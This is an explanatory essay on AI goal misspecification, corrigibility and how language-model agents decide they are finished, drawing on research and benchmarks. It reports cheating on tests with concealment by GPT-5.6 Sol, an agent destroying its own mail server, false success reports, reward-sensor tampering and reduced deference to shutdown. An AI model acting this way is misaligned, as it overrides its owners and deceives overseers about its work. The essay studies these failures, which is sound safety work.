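This happens even without malice or error, and it needn't be bad if the lowest value is tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad. For every level of utility, however low, the set of possible states at least that good for the person must be compact. Here that means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If an omitted feature can also fall far enough, pushing the robot's goal as high as possible will eventually bring the person's utility down to any given level or below. Conversely, without compactness, some incomplete goal can be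 pushed to its limit while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

In a simple case, a measures the water supply and b the state of the workshop. Mickey's utility is a + b, and the limit on resources is e^a + e^b ≤ 2. Both start at 0. The broom's goal includes only a. Letting b fall to −10 allows a to rise to about 0.693, but Mickey's utility drops to about −9.3. Letting b fall to −20 allows a to rise by only about 0.00002 more. A maximiser would still do this, because a rises and its goal doesn't include b.

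Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a website that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the goal, because those are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each:

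| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | The system's goal | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete goal works well at first. Someone who tested the system only up to the second row would conclude that the goal was good. The number that the system maximises does not show that the total has begun to fall.

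The theorems don't quite apply to "fill the cauldron", because they assume that more is always better, and a full cauldron can't get any fuller. A broom with that goal could stop before the floor got wet. But a broom that maximises the *probability* of a full cauldron can always increase that probability, which brings it much closer to the case the theorems cover.

One remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted feature as it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when there are many omitted features and nobody has listed them. Another remedy is for the person to check on the robot at regular intervals and either give it a new goal or switch it off. In the worst case, the robot could ruin an omitted feature for a negligible gain before the first check, so regular checks achieve nothing and the person should switch it off immediately.

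The prospects improve if the robot never wastes resources, because the person can then tell it to work on the features that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. On the website, the robot would work on revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, and the person would then stop it. The robot can't recognise that point itself, since its goal would score higher at 7, so the person who can switch it off still has to decide what counts as enough.

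A designer can also spoil a goal by adding rewards for steps towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward that gives a little credit for an instrumental goal as if it were terminal. Suppose the broom earns 1,000 for filling a cauldron but must then wait 100 steps before starting another. To encourage the broom, the designer adds 50 for every step it spends at the river. Filling cauldrons earns about 10 a step and standing at the river earns 50, so the broom stays at the river. The paper proves that, in an example with this structure, even slight credit for the means can cause severe misalignment if the wait is long enough and the final reward is large enough.

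*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a real case of omission. An AI agent was keeping a secret for someone other than its owner, and it destroyed its own mail server to protect the secret. It could have asked the person to change a password instead. Destroying the server may have kept the secret safe, but the agent didn't realise that its owner would no longer be able to use the server for email. The paper compares this to the frame problem, the old difficulty of telling a machine everything that an action changes and everything it leaves alone. This single case doesn't show how often agents do such things.

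### When the world turns out to be different

A goal can be complete and correctly tested and still lose its meaning when the agent learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its program defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new description of the world may contain no atoms in the old sense. The goal would then be undefined, and the agent would have to translate it before it could plan.

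de Blanc proposes to translate goals by matching the structure of the two descriptions. The method looks for a map from new states to old ones, and another back again, such that each description can predict what the other predicts about the results of actions and about what the agent will see. His test case is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five cells. After ten attempts from random starting points, the best map his program found sent the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand there.

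Most people would give the same answer, but the goal was an easy one because the agent can see when it is at either end, whereas all the middle cells look alike. De Blanc's program mapped the new middle cell about half to the old second cell and half to the old third. Had the goal been to stand in the old third cell, the new fourth cell would have been worth 1 and the new third about 0.5, and it isn't obvious that the designer would have wanted this. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models.

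An agent whose utility depends only on its observations avoids the crisis, because its sensors stay the same whatever it believes about physics. He rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for it that the agent may try to manipulate. Defining the goal over a world model instead removes the agent's reason to delude itself with false observations, but the goal may no longer be well defined when the model changes.

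### A pass that may not be a success

Software tests clearly show the difference between what a designer tests and what the designer meant, because a program can pass them without doing the job. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the evaluation used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

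METR detected more cheating than it had in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model took advantage of bugs in the testing software, got hold of solutions it wasn't meant to see and tried to conceal what it had done. R&D World gives the three estimates that resulted:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
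|---|---|
| Failures, which is METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Successes | Over 270 hours |

The last estimate is about 24 times the first, though the model's behavior was the same for all three. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. As Transformer explains, leaving the attempts out discards some of the most informative tasks, and the interval becomes too wide to be of much use. Counting them as successes gives an estimate well beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. Counting them as failures seems right if the question is whether the model did the work as intended, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly.

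The usual rule also depends on a second test, the one that detects cheating, and an attempt that METR missed would still count as a success. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, which presumably helped. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.)

These results fit the idea that the model's real goal was to pass the checker, but they don't establish it. Training may have rewarded whatever produced a pass, giving the model a habit of exploiting bugs without any goal about checkers, much as the blue-minimising robot shoots without aiming to rid the world of blue. The model's attempts to hide what it had done are harder to explain as a simple habit, though training could have reinforced those too.

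### Leaving the goal uncertain

If designers can't write down exactly what they mean, they could have the machine treat the goal as something it doesn't yet know. In an assistance game, a person and a robot both get their utility from what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person says and does. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent that goes straight to the user reasons this way.

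The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows why such a robot might let people stop it. The robot can act, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the broom thinks that another bucket is worth 1 to Mickey with probability 0.9, and −2 with probability 0.1 because it would flood the floor:

- pouring is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7;
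- asking is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, if Mickey always decides correctly.

So the broom asks, and it treats being switched off as useful information about its goal. But if Mickey decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 0.9 − 1.1e, and the broom should ask only if e is below about 0.18. Once the broom is 99 per cent sure that Mickey wants the water, it should ask only if he is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. A robot therefore has less incentive to defer as it becomes surer of the goal.

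Uncertainty about what Mickey wants can also give a maximiser a reason to stop pouring without asking anyone. If the broom thinks there is one chance in 100 that Mickey minds wet floors, and that in that case each extra bucket is 0.01 worse for him, the expected penalty is 0.0001 a bucket. A penalty of that size stopped the earlier broom after six buckets. This works without writing "and keep the floor dry" into the broom's goal, as long as someone gives it beliefs in which wet floors might matter.

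Those beliefs are the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how a person's words and actions relate to it. The designer has to specify that relation, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as uninformative. An agent that has an incentive to learn what people want may also use unpleasant means, such as forceful interrogation.

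The broom may also corrupt its own evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that doesn't know the true utility function and sees only a reward, which its own actions can distort. If the broom alters its reward sensor so that it always reads 1, the sensor no longer carries information about Mickey's wishes. A broom that didn't allow for this would conclude that everything it did fully satisfied him.

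Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns the goal but plans as if nobody would ever change how it learns. If the learning process went wrong, people could then replace it without the agent resisting. This seems more robust than uncertainty alone, since it doesn't require the agent to stay unsure of its goal.

### Relying on a language model

In the 2015 discussion, one participant said that an AI takes its terminal goal completely literally and lacks the sense to consider what its designer probably meant. That was a fair description of a two-line scoring function. A language model, trained on vast amounts of text, could probably explain that Nora doesn't want arsenic in her tea. It can usually also explain that someone who says "fill the cauldron" wants it filled nearly to the brim, soon, and without spilling water on the floor.

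*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to prefer this approach. It argues that values are very complex and mostly implicit, because they come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different circumstances. It compares them with the values that language models learn from text and human feedback, and concludes that no mathematically defined utility function could capture such values. This is too strong if it means that no such function exists, since a network that scores outcomes computes one. But it is plausible that nobody could write the function out by hand, and a designer who relies on a language model doesn't have to.

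A designer can use the language model's understanding in two ways. One is to make the model an evaluator and have another system search for plans that the model scores highly. The model then has the same role as the evaluator that classified a mirror as water, though its judgments are much more accurate. It may classify mirrors correctly, but a strong enough search could still find something that it misjudges.

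The other way is to give the instruction to a language model that acts on it directly. There is then no separate search that could find flaws in an evaluator, and the model may not have a fixed terminal goal at all. A participant in a discussion titled *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* thinks real learning systems have something closer to a spread of possible goals, which depends on the situation and changes with experience. On this view, a model trained in complex environments would be uncertain about values by default, though the participant doubts that people could persuade a much smarter one.

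However, an agent can understand an instruction without acting on that understanding. The agent that destroyed its mail server apparently failed to see what this would do to its owner, and a more capable model might have seen it. Better understanding may not help with GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model that hides how it passed a test may well be able to tell that the testers wouldn't accept the method.

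If the model does act on a sensible reading of "fill the cauldron", it has a satisfaction criterion that nobody wrote. The designer doesn't have to specify how full is full enough, but the program also contains no threshold such as "90" that the designer can change. The designer can ask the model what it would count as full, but then has to check whether it stops at that level.

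## How language-model agents decide that they have finished

Even if a language model correctly interprets "fill the cauldron", it must also detect that the cauldron is full and then do something that makes it stop. On its own, a model only writes a reply and stops until it gets new input. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program, called the runtime, runs it in a loop. The runtime sends the model the task and the history so far. The model's reply may include a tool call, a request to run a command, search the web or change a booking. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model.

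The stopping rule is therefore part of the runtime. Any judgement that the goal is met usually happens in the model, and the runtime has to infer it from what the model writes.

### What ends the loop

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, looked at seventeen widely used frameworks, the ready-made software with which developers build such loops. They asked how each one decides whether to continue after a turn. In normal use, the answers were:

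| What ends the loop | Frameworks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A reply with no tool call | 6 | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK |
| A call to a special "finish" tool | 3 | smolagents, AutoGPT's classic version |
| A set phrase in the model's text | 2 | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A signal from the model that the documentation doesn't specify | 2 | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| A state or counter that the runtime keeps | 3 | LlamaIndex, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
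| Not documented | 1 | CrewAI |

Thirteen of the seventeen frameworks rely on something the model writes. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover the field rather than sampling them, so the counts don't show how common each rule is among agents in use.

Many frameworks also have a step limit, which ends the run whether or not the task is done. The default limit is 20 steps in Vercel's AI SDK and 500 in OpenHands, which runs coding agents.

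The most common rule in the table, that an agent has finished when it replies without a tool call, is ambiguous because a model also replies this way when it asks a question, reports progress or gives up. OpenHands records any such reply as "finished", which its code defines as having completed the task. A different part of the program assigns a separate status for being stuck. When Wang and colleagues tested this rule, 45.5 per cent of runs stalled because the agent replied when it should have acted, handing control to a user who had nothing to add.

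A runtime can wait for the model to stop calling tools. This works for any task without changes, which probably explains why it is popular. The runtime can instead test the state of the task, but then somebody has to write a test for each task.

### What agents report about their progress

If the runtime relies on the model to report that the task is done, it can stop before the goal is met. Wang and colleagues give an example from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent had to fix a slow phone connection so that it reached at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5, then called the tool that declares the task done, and the runtime stopped.

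To see how such mistakes are distributed, they added one instruction to the benchmark, requiring the agent to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They worked out the correct tag for each message by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation and reading its state.

Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks mostly left the tag out. The others included four generations from OpenAI, which changed in an unexpected way:

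| Model | Correct before acting | Correct when partly done | Correct when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| gpt-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| gpt-6-astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The older models lost track of their progress midway through a task, but they didn't usually tag it as completed. Among the five models that were worst at this point, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong tags were for a stage the task had already passed, and the other 10 to 18 per cent were "completed". The newest model never tagged a half-done task wrongly, but it tagged more than half of the finished ones as unfinished.

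In twenty of the tasks, the right outcome is to transfer the customer to a human, and the benchmark counts the task as completed after the transfer. gpt-6-astra reported completion 0 times out of 18 at that point. In the other tasks, it reported completion 0 times out of 42 before the customer had said anything to suggest that the problem was solved. It isn't clear that this is a mistake. A customer who has just been transferred still has a broken phone, and an agent has good reason to wait until the customer confirms that a repair has worked. The benchmark and the model seem to use different criteria for "completed", and the instruction, which was only that nothing should remain to be done, doesn't determine which one applies. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model interprets the tag as "issue resolved", but they don't claim to have shown it.

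The last two models both put their tags inside a data format that the original scoring program couldn't read, so the table gives their scores after the wrapping was removed. gpt-6-astra used this format in all 1,091 of its replies. Without that removal it scores zero at every stage, and a runtime that relied on the tags would have received no usable information from it.

Real conversations reach each stage at different moments, so Wang and colleagues also wrote twelve scripted tasks in which every model had to answer at the same points. In one, the user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After the meeting has moved, the model should report that the task is partly done. Six of the seven models in the main test scored 29 to 89 percentage points higher at the end of the task than before the end.

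However, the models often scored low in the middle because they left out the report or skipped straight to notifying the participants. Most of the low scores don't mean that the models misjudged their progress. Telling a model which stage it had reached made little difference, though it should have helped a lot if ignorance were the problem. When models had to mark only their final reply, they did so correctly 99 per cent of the time.

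False reports of completion rose much more, from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent, when Wang and colleagues took away the tool for the unfinished step and told the model that another system was responsible for that step. They made both changes at once, so this comparison can't show which mattered more. The task was just as unfinished as before; in the meeting example, the model would report completion although nobody had been notified. A person who said "done" at that point might mean that she had done her part, but a runtime that takes "completed" to mean that the participants know about the new time would stop too early.

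Requiring agents to report their stage can also reduce how many tasks they complete. In a trial with eight models, agents that had to do so completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than agents whose runtime stopped at the first reply without a tool call. Of the reporting runs, 22.7 per cent ended because the stage marker was missing and 1.6 per cent ended with a premature claim of completion. The reporting agents also had longer instructions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

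The tags gave the models an explicit way to announce completion, but each model still had to decide what "completed" required. Where a program can read the state of the task directly, Wang and colleagues recommend checking the model's report against that state.

### Real checks of the wrong thing

An agent can also test its work before it stops. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 51 tasks that required getting researchers' published code to run. Each task supplied a paper, its code and a clean virtual machine. The agent had to install what the code needed, try it out, write a short guide giving the status as success, partial or failed, and call a finish tool. A hidden verifier then ran a small version of an experiment from the paper.

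Five models attempted every task, making 255 runs, of which 74 passed. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent ended the run itself. The other 79 ran out of time or steps.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Passed | Failed | Failed but reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 28 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 3 | 42 | 17 |
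| Grok-4.20 | 32 | 4 | 28 | 11 |
| All | 161 | 59 | 102 | 60 |

One of the 59 passing runs reported only partial success. Even if the other 58 all reported success, reports of success were right 58 times and wrong 60 times, so they were correct only about half the time. Reports of partial success were far more informative, because 32 of the 33 runs that gave one failed. The three strongest models never reported partial success in a failed run that they had ended themselves.

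Carelessness explains only some of this. In 86 of the 102 runs, the agent had run a real check, such as a script or a short training run using the paper's code, but the check tested something other than what the task required, or something weaker. Yuanli Wang and colleagues call this self-validation drift. In the other 16 runs, the agent had only imported a library, printed a help message or run a toy example.

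One case concerns AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training a small number of extra parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA library and wrote a test with a toy model. When the test passed, the agent reported success and stopped. The experiment in the paper adapts a real language model, which requires other libraries from the company Hugging Face. The toy model didn't need them, so the agent never installed them, and the verifier crashed on a missing module.

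The agent's test correctly showed that the library worked, and the agent stopped because this met its criterion. But the agent had chosen that criterion itself, and it was weaker than the satisfaction condition, which was that the paper's experiment would run.

The instructions were partly to blame, because they didn't specify which experiment would count. They told the agent to "run a simple smoke test", suggested a small demo and forbade the full experiments. They also mentioned that the user would run experiments on the machine later, from which a careful agent could have inferred that the paper's own script ought to start. Yuanli Wang and colleagues didn't test how much it would have helped to give agents the verifier's criterion.

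A general-purpose criterion isn't enough to detect failure. The verifier first searched the logs for crashes, missing software and failed compilation, but 99 of the 181 failed runs got past this stage, and only a check written for the particular task caught them. For the AdaLoRA task, the check trained on 64 examples for three steps and looked for a file that only the paper's method produces. The researchers wrote each check by hand after getting the code to run themselves, which is why there are only 51 tasks.

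Yuanli Wang and colleagues want future agents to derive checks of this kind from the paper and the code. That would remove the labour, but the agent would then set the standard for its own work. GPT-5.3-Codex had both the paper and the code, and it wrote a standard that its work already met. Newer models may choose better tests. The study used only OpenHands, so the same models might also choose better tests in other software.

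### Stopping late and giving up

In 15 of the 74 passing runs in DeployBench, the machine was ready but the agent was still working when it reached the time or step limit. Some agents may have been writing their guides at that point, and others may not have realised that the set-up was good enough. The verifier inspected only the final state, so its results don't show how long each agent continued after the set-up first worked.

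Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define both kinds of mistake formally, for a tool that looks for the causes of failure in records of agents' runs. Put into words, the definitions are:

- **termination miss:** the record contains a final answer, and the agent reasoned or called tools after giving it;
- **premature termination:** the agent's last output doesn't satisfy the end conditions stated in the conversation.

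A language model decides whether each definition applies. Repeating steps without progress is a separate category, called a step loop.

Termination miss depends on whether the agent has given a final answer, not on whether it has met its goal. If a broom kept pouring water into a full cauldron without giving a final answer, it would have no termination miss, though it might have a step loop. An agent that gave a wrong answer, noticed the error and went back to correct it could count as having a termination miss, even though it was right to carry on.

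The definition of premature termination refers to a goal, but only as far as somebody has stated it. The tool collects the end conditions from the instructions and compares them with the agent's last output. In the AdaLoRA run, the agent supplied the guide and smoke test that its instructions called for. A judge that compared the agent's final message with those instructions could easily conclude that it had stopped at the right time. An explicit criterion therefore helps the judge assess whether the agent stopped too early, as well as helping the agent decide when to stop, and a weak criterion misleads both in the same way.

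Diagnosing a failure is hard even with the whole record of the run. Bi and colleagues took successful runs, inserted failures of ten kinds and kept 303 of the resulting records. Their tool included the right kind among its findings in 42 to 46 per cent of cases. A language model given only the record and the list of kinds did so in 18 to 21 per cent. Because the researchers inserted the failures in roughly equal numbers, the records can't show which kinds are common in practice.

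The scripted tests in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* show a milder failure to stop. After the task was over and the model had reported completion, most of the models sent another report that was not due, at rates of 90 to 100 per cent. An extra message does little harm by itself, but it shows that a model can correctly report that it has finished and still not stop.

Agents can also stop because they wrongly conclude that the goal is impossible. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent on their own computers for three weeks, giving it 1,258 commands in twelve desktop applications. The agent, running on GPT-5, completed 52.5 per cent of them. It partly completed another 431, getting through 68 per cent of the necessary steps on average before it failed. The researchers later tried four other models on the same commands, and these completed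 between 37.9 and 48.5 per cent.

Agents repeatedly misjudged when to stop, clicked on controls that weren't there, and lost track of parts of the request. In one case, an agent asked to set custom margins in Microsoft Word couldn't find the setting and wrongly reported that Word had no such option. In the construct of Winikoff and colleagues, this would be an agent mistakenly judging that its condition for giving up was true.

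A sighted user could often spot a wrong report from the agent by glancing at the screen. Screen readers speak a window's contents one item at a time, so a blind user has to do much more work to check whether the agent has finished, or whether Word lacks the option. Some participants stopped giving the agent certain kinds of task after it failed at them several times. The success rates therefore cover only the tasks that participants still thought worth trying.

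### Evidence-carrying termination

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) proposes that the runtime should let an agent stop only after the agent proves that stopping is justified. Liu calls this method evidence-carrying termination. Other systems already require an agent to pass certain checks before it finishes, and Liu claims novelty only for this combination of checks and the tests of it.

Suppose the user wants to know how much more a shop in Leeds sold in June than a shop in York. (The example is not Liu's.) The method has four parts:

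- The **task contract** lists what a finished answer must contain. Here it requires one number, calculated as a difference, from figures for those two shops in June.
- The **evidence ledger** holds a receipt for each tool call, recording what the agent asked for, what came back, whether the call succeeded, and which shop and dates it covered.
- The **certificate** is the agent's case for stopping. It gives the answer, say 250, names the receipts behind it and states the calculation.
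- The **verifier** is an ordinary program, with no language model in it, that compares the other three.

The verifier first checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, and that it supplies every required part of the answer. It then looks up each receipt to check that the call succeeded and covered the right shop and dates. Finally, it repeats the calculation. If the ledger has 1,200 for Leeds and 950 for York, the result is 250 and the agent may stop.

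If the agent had used York's figure for May, the subtraction might still be correct, but the receipt would have the wrong dates, so the verifier would return "continue" with the reason. The verifier never marks a task as impossible. A separate rule determines whether the agent is stuck, because better evidence may still be available after a certificate fails.

Liu tested this on 48 artificial tasks, made by generating eight small sets of data and asking six types of question about each. The types included looking up a value, adding values up, comparing two dates and recognising that data were missing. Each task came in nine versions, one ready to finish and eight with a fault. Among the faults were a missing part of the answer, evidence about the wrong entity, a reference to a receipt that didn't exist, and a number altered after the agent had retrieved it. The main results come from 36 tasks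 that Liu had kept aside:

| What decides whether the agent may stop | Let it stop in faulty versions (of 288) | Didn't let it finish in sound versions (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| A critic from existing agent software | 252 | 0 |
| A language model that reads the whole record | 56 | 18 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 |

Liu chose faults that break the rules the verifier enforces, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the program does what its author intended. The test is more informative about the alternative, a language model, which caught most of the faults but also rejected half of the sound answers.

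In a second experiment, agents could keep working after a refusal. The experiment used 24 new tasks, each starting either from a complete record or from one that lacked something the agent could still obtain. Liu excluded two tasks from the main analysis because they tested what happens when the evidence itself is untrustworthy. When starting from incomplete records, agents stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs under the existing software and in none under evidence-carrying termination.

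However, refusing bad certificates didn't make the agents much better at finishing. They reached a properly supported answer in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 with the existing software. The other 35 runs didn't reach one within the limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls. The method also used about 0.9 more turns and 4,700 more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run.

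The tasks are small and artificial, all of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, and nobody has yet reported an independent replication. The verifier can redo only calculations from a fixed list, such as sums, differences and rankings, so it couldn't judge whether an essay is persuasive or whether an agent has treated a customer politely.

Liu also states that a certificate shows that the agent's record supports the answer, not that the answer is true. If the software that writes the receipts is faulty or falsifies them, a false answer can have a perfect certificate. The broom with a cracked cauldron could have one too, since its camera did show water at the brim.

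The agent doesn't write the contract during a run, so it can't lower the standard to fit its work, as GPT-5.3-Codex in effect did with its toy model. But the verifier can't detect when the contract's author has left out a requirement. If a similar contract for the AdaLoRA task required only that the library load and run, the toy test would meet it, and the verifier would approve the same useless machine. To require that the paper's own script run, the contract's author would have to know that the user needed this.
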